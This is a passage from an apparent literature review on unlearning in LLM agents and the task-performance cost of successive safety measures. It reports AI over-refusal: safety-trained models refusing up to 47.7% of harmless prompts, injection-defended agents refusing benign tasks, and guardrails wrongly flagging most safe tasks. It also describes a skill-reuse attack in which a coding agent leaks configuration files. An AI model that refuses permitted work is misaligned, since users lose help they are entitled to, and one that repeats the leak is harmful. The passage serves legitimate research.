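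Suppose four real attempts all succeed and earn 10 points, and that $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1. The forget trajectory then earns 9.9. If GiRPO included it in the mean and standard deviation, each real attempt would get an advantage of +0.5 and the forget trajectory would get −2. Training would reinforce all four real attempts although none was better than the others. If all four had failed, the same calculation would reinforce the failures. When the mean and standard deviation come from the real attempts alone, their advantages are zero and the forget trajectory gets −0.1. The limit $\lambda$ is necessary because $\sigma$ is zero here, and dividing by $\epsilon$ alone would give the forget trajectory a very large negative advantage.

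Shi and Wang credit much of GiRPO's success to treating the trajectory as a unit, whereas the older methods they tested split it into prompt–response pairs. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since each of those prompts also contains the preceding history. At the start of each update, GiRPO pushes against the forget trajectory in the same direction as gradient ascent on the trajectory's actions, but limits the size of the push. That limit and the rewards for completing the target tasks in other ways may explain more of the result than treating the trajectory as a unit does.

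GiRPO's push against an unwanted answer stays strong even as the answer becomes unlikely, whereas NPO's fades. When Shi and Wang set both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ to 1, the forget trajectories had an average advantage of −0.995, so nearly all of them got almost the maximum push. This did little damage in one round, but nothing in the formula would stop the push from continuing through a long sequence of rounds.

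### Target tasks and other tasks

The Clean experiment shows how much the reported loss in task performance depends on the tasks included. Overall success in the table weights each of the two groups by its number of tasks.

| Training | Success on Clean tasks | Success on other tasks | Overall success | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 91.5% | 87.3% | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.9% | 76.6% | 62.8% | 0.2% |
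| DPO | 83.9% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 0.5% |
| NPO combined with GRPO | 82.5% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| GRPO without a forget signal | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 23.4% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 1.4% |

NPO lowered success by 90.3 points on the Clean tasks, by 1.7 points on the others and by 17.9 points overall. The agent should still clean the object, so almost all of the drop on the Clean tasks is damage. A developer who tested only the other tasks would miss it and conclude that NPO did almost no damage. That conclusion would be reasonable if the aim were an agent that never cleans anything, as it might be for a hazardous skill. The damage also improves the exact match result, because an agent that can no longer do the task will not repeat the trajectory either.

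Results for the other tasks also varied around their average. Under NPO, success fell by 6.4 points on Cool tasks but rose by 2.2 points on Heat tasks.

NPO's collapse on Clean tasks depended heavily on the original retain set, which contained only trajectories from other task types. Shi and Wang repeated the experiment with a retain set of alternative trajectories for the Clean tasks. Success on Clean tasks then fell by only 3.7 points, but Cool tasks lost 20.1 points and tasks that involve placing two objects lost 10.5. When task types are weighted by their number of tasks, the overall loss shrank from 17.9 to 7.0 points, but the loss on tasks other than Clean, which the new retain set left out, grew from 1.7 to 7.8. Exact match was also higher, at 12.0%, so the agent had forgotten less.

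The retain weight mattered just as much for gradient ascent. With a weight of 1, the agent completed about 32% of the other tasks, compared with 76.6% with a weight of 10. It failed nearly all the Clean tasks at both weights.

### What the control reveals about GiRPO

GiRPO scored 2.4 points below the GRPO agent overall, with a gap of 3.8 points on Clean tasks and 2.1 points on other tasks. Compared with the original agent, its success rate was 3.1 points lower on Clean tasks and 1.2 points higher on the rest, for a small overall gain. But that comparison can hide a loss from unlearning, because GiRPO also gives the agent more practice, which can improve its performance. The GRPO agent is a better baseline because it is closer to a matched control.

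The safety gain is also smaller when compared with GRPO alone. Exact match on Clean tasks fell by 32.5 points under GiRPO, but it also fell by 10.5 points under GRPO alone, probably because further training changes an agent's behavior anyway. The forget signal therefore accounts for about 22 of the 32.5 points.

The table gives results for the original agent, the GRPO control and GiRPO, in that order.

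| Experiment | Success on target tasks | Success on other tasks | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5 / 92.2 / 88.4 | 87.3 / 90.6 / 88.5 | 33.9 / 23.4 / 1.4 |
| Heat | 91.1 / 93.0 / 87.6 | 87.6 / 87.6 / 87.1 | 26.6 / 13.5 / 3.7 |
| Cool | 83.7 / 88.6 / 86.5 | 88.8 / 89.0 / 88.8 | 19.7 / 13.1 / 3.6 |
| Mixed | 82.0 / 85.3 / 87.0 | 88.2 / 88.5 / 88.6 | 19.0 / 12.0 / 6.7 |
| WebShop | 68.1 / 62.4 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 67.3 / 66.6 | 19.4 / 15.5 / 3.9 |

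In the three experiments that targeted a whole task type, GiRPO scored 2.1 to 5.4 points below the control on target tasks. It scored 1.7 points above the control in the mixed experiment and 13.8 points above it on WebShop. Unlearning a shopping task is unlikely to improve an agent's performance on it, so something else probably explains the WebShop result.

The most likely explanation is that the control is not fully matched. Shi and Wang trained it only on the other tasks, while the GiRPO agent also practised the target tasks and was rewarded for completing them. The control's WebShop scores fit this explanation, as they rose by 3.7 points on the tasks it practised and fell by 5.7 points on the target tasks. Chance alone is a weaker explanation. With 100 target tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference between two independent agents would be about 6.5 points, and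 five attempts per task make it smaller.

GiRPO did worse on Clean, Heat and Cool tasks than a control that had never practised them. If practice helps, these losses probably understate how much the forget signal harms performance. A fully matched control would practise every task as GiRPO does, but with no forget trajectory in the group. Shi and Wang also don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so small gaps, such as the 0.5 points on other tasks in the Heat experiment, could easily be noise.

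### Gains, losses and partial forgetting

Shi and Wang also split the Clean tasks by whether the forget trajectory had succeeded. After GiRPO, the success rate fell from 100% to 92.9% on the 595 tasks with successful trajectories and rose from 0% to 40% on the 55 with failed ones. They conclude that unlearning successful trajectories inevitably harms performance and that unlearning failed ones helps.

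The split doesn't support this, because it defines the groups by the outcome of a single attempt. An unchanged agent would also fail some of the 595 tasks on a second try and complete some of the 55. The percentages amount to 42 lost tasks and 22 gained, a net loss of 20 out of 650, the same 3.1 points as before. To separate the effect of unlearning from chance, the researchers would need to run the original agent again on the same two groups.

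An agent that changes one harmless action in a poisoned trajectory no longer counts as an exact match, even though it may still take the harmful action. Shi and Wang therefore asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how similar the new and forgotten strategies were. On Clean tasks, similarity fell from 83.0% to 60.5% under GiRPO and did not change under the control. In the mixed experiment, it fell to 70.4% under GiRPO and to 71.4% under the control, so by this measure the forget signal accounted for only one percentage point of the drop.

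High similarity is partly unavoidable because there are few sensible ways to heat an egg. Neither score measures whether the agent would still run the microwave to smuggle out a hidden object. Researchers could plant harmful actions in a test and count how often the agent takes them.

### Telling the agent what to avoid

A developer who can't change the weights can delete entries from the agent's memory and instruct the agent not to act on what they contained. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn a request, such as forgetting all heating tasks, into detailed instructions. They tested the instructions on ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, using four kinds of request. Success on the remaining tasks fell in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 5 points and an average of 2.3. Their version of ALFWorld has 134 tasks, which is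 too few to show that any single drop is real, but success is unlikely to have fallen in every comparison by chance.

Some of the losses occurred because agents interpreted the instructions too broadly. When the instructions were written as Python code, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 88% to 71% after a request to forget heating tasks. In one case, it refused to put an object in a microwave although the task did not involve heating.

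Shi and Wang adapted this approach to their own forget trajectories, with their own implementation because Ye and colleagues had not published their code. With one trajectory in the prompt, the agent kept its success rate but also largely kept the behavior it was meant to unlearn. Exact match on Clean tasks fell only from 33.9% to 29.4%. With 50 trajectories in a shared prompt, exact match over all task types fell from 22.8% to 9.2%, but the success rate also fell, from 88.1% to 76.6% overall and by 21.2 points on Cool tasks.

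This suggests that unlearning by instruction also reduces task performance more as requests accumulate, even though no weights change. But the agent received all 50 trajectories at once, so the test does not show how success would decline as a developer added them one by one. Ye and colleagues allow up to five attempts at unlearning, but these are retries of the same request.

### Agents with memory and search

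Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, built AUBench to test unlearned models that have a memory store and a search tool. They removed ten of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then asked 200 questions about those authors and 3,800 about the other 190. Each model answered alone, with records from a memory store in its prompt, with a search tool over a fixed collection of author profiles, or with both.

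Each cell shows word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100, first for forgotten authors and then for retained authors.

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain prediction loss | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain KL loss | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
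| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain prediction loss | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain KL loss | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Memory raised the average score on retained authors from 34.9 to 56.8. Search lowered it from 34.9 to 17.3, although the tool searched profiles of TOFU's authors. The low scores on forgotten authors with search therefore reflect a general failure to answer rather than successful forgetting.

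Part of the failure shows in how the models used the search tool. With search alone, the Qwen models returned an empty answer to between 24% and 53% of questions about retained authors. The Llama models almost never returned empty answers, but the one treated with NPO called the tool on 48.5% of these questions, compared with more than 97% for the other two Llama models. Tests of factual recall without tools would not detect either problem.

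The ranking of methods also changed. When the Qwen models answered alone, the one trained with gradient ascent and the KL loss forgot the most and scored lowest on retained authors. With memory and search together, it scored highest on both forgetting and retained authors. It had almost stopped calling the tool, doing so on 0.1% of questions about retained authors, so it avoided the empty answers that lowered the other two models' scores.

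However, tool use does not fully explain the model's high score. It scored 63.0 on retained authors with both sources and 48.8 with memory alone, but it almost never called the tool, so the tool can't have supplied the extra answers. The change in prompt or answer format probably caused this 14-point difference, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

It is also unclear why memory raised scores on forgotten authors in five of the six cases. Lin and colleagues say it restored access to the removed facts, but according to a figure in their paper, neither the memory nor the search profiles contained any record of these authors. If the figure is right, the extra word overlap must have come from something else, such as records of other authors with similar wording.

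AUBench cannot show how much unlearning reduced these agents' performance, because Lin and colleagues tested the original models only without memory or search. For example, after gradient ascent with the prediction loss, Llama scored 48.7 on retained authors without either tool and 24.8 with search. Lin and colleagues suggest that altered knowledge conflicts with the search results, so unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to use them. But the original model might also have scored about 25 with search, in which case unlearning hardly lowered this score. Testing the two original models with memory, with search and with both would settle the question.

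### Facts the agent can look up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested the original model as an agent. Their method, agentic tool unlearning, has two stages. The first applies an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO. In the second, the model practises with simulated tools, and another language model judges each complete trajectory. On questions about the forget set, a refusal earns +1, searching for the forgotten fact earns −0.5 even if the search is unsuccessful, and revealing the fact earns −2. On retained questions, a correct answer earns +1 and an unnecessary refusal earns −1. The second stage also includes 80 unrelated tool tasks, such as querying a database or checking a calendar for conflicts, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools.

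The researchers used famous people from RWKU and the Harry Potter books from MUSE. The last two columns show scores for the original model, the model after NPO, and the model after both stages.

| Test | Retained facts, model alone | Retained facts, agent | Forgotten facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 52.7 → 52.6 | 63.8 → 60.6 → 55.8 | 74.6 → 68.6 → 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.1 → 64.1 | 64.7 → 77.2 → 71.1 | 67.6 → 61.7 → 41.5 |
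| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 69.5 → 45.1 | 79.3 → 80.7 → 85.7 | 86.7 → 86.0 → 33.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 53.4 → 47.0 | 67.8 → 56.7 → 55.1 | 43.3 → 29.8 → 15.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.4 → 25.4 | 43.9 → 44.1 → 40.5 | 34.9 → 32.9 → 22.4 |

The performance a model loses when it answers alone poorly predicts what it loses as an agent. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen-3-8B scored 24.4 points lower on facts it was meant to retain when it answered alone, but no lower when it had tools, presumably because it could look up what it had forgotten. On the Harry Potter books, Qwen-3-4B lost 6.4 points alone and 11.1 as an agent. Tools can therefore compensate for lost knowledge, but unlearning may also harm the model's ability to use them. Which effect was larger varied between models and tests.

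After both stages, the agents scored between 12.7 points below and 6.4 points above the original agent on retained facts. The gains don't rule out a loss from unlearning, because the second stage trains the model to answer with tools. An agent given the same practice without the penalties might have gained more, just as GRPO alone beat the original agent on ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues did not include this control.

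Their comparison of second stages on RWKU shows a trade-off between removing forgotten facts and keeping retained ones. All started from the same Qwen-3-4B model after NPO, which scored 68.6 on forgotten facts and 60.6 on retained ones when run as an agent. Training on pairs of better and worse trajectories lowered the score on forgotten facts to 58.1 and left retained facts almost unchanged at 60.5. The full method lowered the score on forgotten facts about twice as much, to 47.5, but also lowered the score on retained facts by almost five points, to 55.8.

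The researchers also tested tools that the model had not practised with, including an airline booking system and a mock command line. The original model solved 32 of the 40 tasks (80.0%), the NPO model 37 (92.5%) and the final model 35 (87.5%). NPO involved no tool training, so with this few tasks its five extra successes are more likely to be noise than a benefit of unlearning. A test this noisy could also miss a serious drop in performance.

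The 2025 method ToolDelete makes a model forget how to use a particular tool, according to Chen and colleagues. Shi and Wang add that it uses a modified form of task-vector subtraction. An agent unlearned this way is meant to fail tasks that require the deleted tool. The unwanted capability loss is the drop in performance on tasks it could complete without that tool, so a single success rate over all tasks would mix the safety gain with the capability loss.

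### Removing records from weights and memory together

An agent can write a deleted fact back into its memory if the model's weights still contain it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*, and their system removes the information from both the memory and the weights. It first blocks the agent from retrieving the unwanted records. It then follows links from those records to the summaries and other entries built from them, and deletes those that have no other source. Finally, it trains the model to respond to the forget set like a randomly initialized model, which makes its answers uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

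They tested the system on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. After the system unlearned 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 89.3% to 73.0%. Accuracy went from 91.0% to 92.5% on unseen MedQA questions and from 87.3% to 90.5% on other medical tests. These rises are best treated as no detectable change, because standard deviations over three runs were as high as 3.5 points. In a separate test of the memory, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on the forgotten records and went from 54% to 56% on the retained ones.

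The forgetting may have gone too far. A model that had never seen the 100 questions should do about as well on them as on other unseen questions, where accuracy was above 90%. But for another set of medical questions, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the memory without the forgotten records, and an agent with unchanged weights scored only 72% on the forgotten questions. By that comparison, 73% looks about right. The published results don't explain why the two comparisons disagree.

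These tests measure medical knowledge in an agent that can retrieve records, not its success on multi-step tasks. One further test ran the agent through a cycle of storing records, answering questions, deleting a record and answering again. The agent never retrieved the deleted record afterwards, and the retained record stayed available. Wang and colleagues say the procedure repeats for further requests, but they tested only one deletion in this cycle.

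### Robots

When unlearning reduces a robot's capabilities, the robot performs worse at physical tasks. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) removed unwanted behaviour from OpenVLA-7B, such as picking up a red cup when instructed to pick up a blue one. The model turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Their method edits selected layers for vision, then for linking images to words, and then for choosing actions.

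On data from real robots, gradient ascent and VLA-Forget both had a forgetting score of 93, but task success was 40% after gradient ascent and 78% after VLA-Forget. The equal forgetting scores make this comparison fairer than most, and it shows that the choice of method alone can nearly double an agent's success rate. NPO had a forgetting score of 90 and a success rate of 74%. On a simpler pushing task, success was 22% after gradient ascent, 65% after NPO and 69% after VLA-Forget.

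VLA-Forget is clearly the least harmful method Ranjan and Polyzou tested, but they give no success rate for the original robot model in these comparisons. VLA-Forget's 78% could therefore be a small drop from 80% or a large one from 95%.

### Repeated rounds remain untested

No known study takes one agent through a sequence of unlearning requests and measures task success after each. The closest is the two-stage training by Chen and colleagues, which applies two safety measures in succession to the same model. On RWKU, Qwen-3-4B lost 3.2 points on retained facts in the first stage and 4.8 in the second, while on MUSE it lost 11.1 and then 1.6. The stages use different methods against the same target, so these losses are weak evidence of whether a third or fourth request would cause a larger loss than the first.

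Repeated unlearning may harm agents as it does question-answering models, because household tasks share many steps, such as finding an object, picking it up and carrying it to an appliance. Removing one set of trajectories may therefore partly erase the next. NPO's damage to Cool tasks when the target was Clean is consistent with this. However, rewards for completing tasks might repair some of the damage in every round, whereas the retain losses in the question-answering experiments could repair it only for the text they sampled.

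Shi and Wang's experiments provide half of what a test for cascading degradation would need, because they removed the Clean, Heat and Cool trajectories separately from the same original agent. Overall success was about 2.4, 1.1 and 0.5 points lower, respectively, with GiRPO than with the GRPO controls. If these losses add up, removing all three in succession should lower success by about 4 points compared with a control that has had three rounds of practice. A much larger loss would be evidence of cascading degradation in an agent.

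## Successive rounds of other safety measures in agents

The closest substitutes for studies of repeated unlearning in agents are studies that apply other safety measures in stages or apply one such measure repeatedly. Many of these measures teach an agent to refuse or to ask before acting, so a fall in task success can mean that the agent refuses legitimate tasks, can no longer do them, or both.

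### Refusal and lost ability

Suppose an agent refuses a share $r$ of legitimate tasks and completes a share $a$ of those it attempts. Its success rate is

$$S = (1-r)\,a.$$

An agent's success rate can fall from 85% to 68% because it starts refusing one task in five, or because it attempts every task but completes fewer. Training on harmless requests may stop the refusals, but the agent has to relearn a lost ability. The risks also differ, since a botched payment may change the account while a refused one leaves it untouched.

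Ordinary ability tests can almost entirely miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to recognize and refuse harmful requests. Its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding such prompts to the training cut that rate to 22.3%, while the safety score fell from 99 to 96. These test prompts are meant to provoke refusals, so everyday requests would trigger far fewer.

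Other defences damage an agent's ability to act. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The defended models timed out on 99% of 97 agent tasks, compared with 13% for undefended models. The defended models refused harmless tasks or issued invalid actions before reading any outside content, then got stuck in retries. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that another defence against prompt injection left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as good as before on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. But those tests involve no tools, so they would not reveal invalid tool calls.

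A guardrail is a separate check that blocks an agent's actions without changing its weights, so it lowers task performance mainly through the actions it blocks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 64.8% of safe tasks. One guardrail wrongly flagged 3.4% of safe tasks, and completion fell to 63.8%. Another wrongly flagged 91.0%, and completion fell to 11.3%. The developer can restore the lost performance by removing the guardrail.

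### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named for the reasoning accuracy a model loses when safety training follows reasoning training. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, which had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The SafeChain data contained long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal data contained a short, fixed thought and a refusal.

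| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy much less, but the model still gave far more harmful answers, so the table can't show which data set lowers accuracy less at equal safety.

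Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that safety training on the R1-ACT data set lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 21.1%. When the model first rephrased the same data in its own words, accuracy fell only to 42.3%, and the safety scores were practically identical. More than half of the loss therefore came from how the training text was written. Rephrasing helped much less with another data set, STAR-1, raising accuracy after safety training only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

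These accuracy scores don't separate refusals from failed reasoning. DirectRefusal's fixed short thoughts might also have taught the model to stop thinking too soon. Counting refusals and measuring reasoning length would help tell these explanations apart.

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ the weights before safety training and $\theta$ the weights after it. This is the capability cost with any gain counted as zero. Averaging it over noisy experiments would overstate the cost, because chance losses would count and chance gains would not.

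Their method tries to prevent the tax by comparing the gradients of the safety loss, $g_s$, and the reasoning loss, $g_r$. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

To a first approximation, the safety update then can't raise the reasoning loss. For a smooth objective, Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining tax after $T$ steps is at most

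$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\lVert \tilde{g}_s^{\,t} + \beta_1 g_r^t\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ the weight on reasoning and $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Every further round adds terms to the sum, so the guarantee weakens with repetition. It also covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones need their own examples, as the 47.7% refusal rate shows.

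### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested two successive training stages on agents. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another scores the trajectory from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose.

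Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them with DPO on pairs of better and worse trajectories. Each run trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with three random splits. Two models served as graders, and the one that graded an agent's training data never scored the final agent. The table averages the results over the four models and both graders, at DPO's usual strength.

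| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 1.97 | 1.71 |

Safety training cost 0.53 points of helpfulness. The helpfulness stage that followed recovered 0.15 points and gave up 0.13 points of safety. Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survived as

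$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for safety and helpfulness training in the order given. The average over the four models was 84%.

The second stage may have been weak. Helpfulness training did not make the original models more helpful, although they scored well below the maximum. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general but could not rule it out. In the half of the experiment graded by Qwen3-32B, safety did not fall in the second stage (2.35 to 2.36), but in the half graded by GPT-5 mini, it fell from 2.01 to 1.74. The two halves also used different training data, so the grader may not be the reason for the difference.

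An agent can score lower on helpfulness without losing ability. Before safety training, one agent guessed a missing dose and changed the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Most users would prefer the second response. An agent that refuses outright usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so the average helpfulness score can't distinguish many sensible questions from a few refusals. Lost ability can also raise the safety score, because a risky tool call that fails usually counts as harmless.

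The experiment is also a weak test of whether an earlier training stage increases the helpfulness lost in a later one. Safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.53 points when applied to the original models and by 0.50 points when applied to models already trained for helpfulness. The helpfulness training therefore did not increase the loss, but it had barely changed the models' scores and had a different aim from safety training. Two successive safety stages would be a better test.

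Across all the training sequences, larger safety gains went with larger helpfulness losses ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both at once did not avoid this trade-off, although GPT-5 and other models in the training data scored well on both. This might be because the combined data set was much smaller than the others.

### Agents that reuse their own skills

Some agents save procedures from past tasks as "skills" and reuse them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard setup. When someone later asks only for the standard setup, the agent leaks the files again.

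The researchers built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In the first 18 tasks, groups of three malicious tasks alternate with groups of three related benign ones, and the agent updates its skills after each group. It then does three benign tasks in a new session, keeping only its saved skills. The researchers' defence, SafeEvolve, checks each new skill and deletes or narrows its unsafe parts. It also ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent retrieves them, and retires those linked to harm. SafeEvolve intervenes in the same skill library after each of the six updates, but never changes the model's weights.

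Mao and colleagues tested the defences on one agent, OpenClaw, with two methods of learning skills.

| Defence | Benign tasks completed during learning | Harm on malicious tasks | Harm on benign tasks in the new session | Benign tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 70.4% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, usefulness signals only | 65.1% | 68.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
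| SecureClaw | 58.4% | 66.9% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 58.0% | 66.0% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 61.3% | 66.2% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The fall from 21.3% to 4.0% applies only to harm that the agent causes during benign tasks, but the agent still carried out 66.0% of malicious requests. Benign performance was nearly constant in the learning phase, at 58.4% and 58.0%, but completion fell by 12.7 points in the new session.

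The version that receives only usefulness signals is close to a matched control because it has the same controls and budget as SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve's harm rate was only 4 points lower than that version's, and its completion rate on benign tasks was 31 points lower. Much of the reduction in harm therefore seems to come from managing the library at all, and the safety signals account for most of the lost performance. SecureClaw, an existing security tool, had one more harmful run out of 150 than SafeEvolve but completed 29 more tasks.

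Retiring skills explains much of the loss in task performance. Without that component, task completion in new sessions rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while the harm rate rose from 4.0% to 5.3%, a difference of two runs. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant designed to preserve useful work, recovered most of the lost performance. It tests repaired skills on benign tasks first and sets doubtful ones aside before retiring them. Even under SafeEvolve, the agent completed more new tasks than one that saved no skills, which completed 24% according to the study's second grader.

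The difference between the two phases could mean that losses accumulate, because the learning score averages over benign tasks that follow one, three and five updates, while the new session follows all six. However, the new tasks also involve tools or file types that the agent has not seen before, and skills may matter more there. Scores after each update would help separate these explanations.

### Agents that learn from experience

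Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that add lessons from past tasks to their prompts. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, before and after the agents gathered experience from benign tasks alone. The share of harmful tasks they completed rose in all 21 comparisons. On harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

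A control experiment rules out longer prompts as the main cause. With a second memory system, GPT-4o reached 51% on the browser tasks, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. Most of the lessons describe how to carry out a task, so they encourage the agent to act.

The agents had sometimes been safe only because they were unable to carry out a harmful task. On some household tasks, experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, this happened mainly because the remembered examples had corrected the format of the agent's output. A safety measure that damages formatting could therefore lower the harmful success rate without making the agent more cautious.

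Zhao and colleagues then mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing such tasks limited the rise in harmful behavior, but success on benign tasks fell notably, which the researchers interpret as over-refusal. The weights never changed, so the decline probably reflects a change in the agent's choices more than a loss of ability.

### Several measures on one agent

Developers often combine safety measures. *S³* (2026) describes SafeHarness, a system with four layers that clean incoming text, check proposed actions, restrict access to tools and undo mistakes. The number of actions blocked by mistake could add up across layers, like the false alarms from O3's detectors. No known study adds different safety measures to an agent one at a time and reports refusals and task success after each.

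Tests of single guardrails are a poor guide to how much utility an agent would lose with several. In *DreamGuard* (2026), an unprotected agent had a utility rate of 94.2% on 52 benign cases and a safety rate of 18.8% on 48 unsafe ones. The DreamGuard guardrail raised safety to 72.9% and lowered utility to 90.4%, a difference of two cases. Another guardrail, SafePred, raised safety only to 41.7% but lowered utility to 67.3%. A more protective measure therefore need not reduce utility more, and two guardrails used together might block the same cases or different ones.

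*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied agents that receive predictions about the consequences of their actions. When the predictions constrained one model's choices, its safety score rose by 5.8 points and its task completion fell by 4.7 points. Only showing agents the predictions often changed their actions without making them safer.

The closest evidence on the task performance lost to several safety measures combined comes from removing SafeEvolve's components one at a time. Removing skill retirement raised new-session completion by 20 points, but removing the component that traces harm to particular skills lowered it by 8.7 points. Adding up the losses from separate components would therefore give the wrong total.

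### Relevance to unlearning

Unlearning methods that train a model to say "I don't know" or that filter its prompts can also cause mistaken refusals. Methods such as NPO and gradient ascent are more likely to damage tool use than to cause mistaken refusals. The empty answers and missing tool calls in AUBench resemble the invalid actions that Li and Zhao found. For both kinds of method, developers should count refusals, invalid actions and failed attempts separately.

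The effect of rephrasing safety data may also carry over to unlearning, but only for methods that train on replacement answers. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to be less likely to produce the text in the forget set, so they have no replacement answers to rephrase. The SafeEvolve results are most relevant to deleting an agent's memories, where removing a whole record can discard useful information along with the unwanted part. They provide little evidence about damage to weights.

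The size of the losses probably does not carry over to repeated unlearning. Refusing harmful requests is largely one behavior, and Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to trigger it, so a second round of refusal training might have little left to change. But each new unlearning request has a different target, so the model has to change again. The 84% figure from ToolEmu measures how much safety survives a different kind of training, so it can't predict how much ability an agent would lose in a second or tenth round of unlearning.

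## How the choice of benchmark changes the measured cost

The capability loss that a study reports depends heavily on its choice of test. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 51 points on safe questions close to the hazardous biology. When researchers replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question, the model's score dropped almost to the level of guessing.

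### Sensitivity to known damage

Researchers can check a utility test by damaging a model on purpose and seeing whether its score falls. Wuerkaixi and colleagues did this by adding random noise to a model's weights. They compared the scores on retained material from TOFU and from their Harry Potter experiment with the score on their own test, TRAVIS. TRAVIS consists of sentences that Llama 2 and Phi models generated on many topics. The researchers used a technique for recognizing training data to make the sentences reflect what the models had originally learned. The model being tested completes each sentence and is scored on word overlap with the expected text.

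| Test | Score without noise | Drop at 0.5% noise | Drop at 1% noise | Drop at 2% noise |
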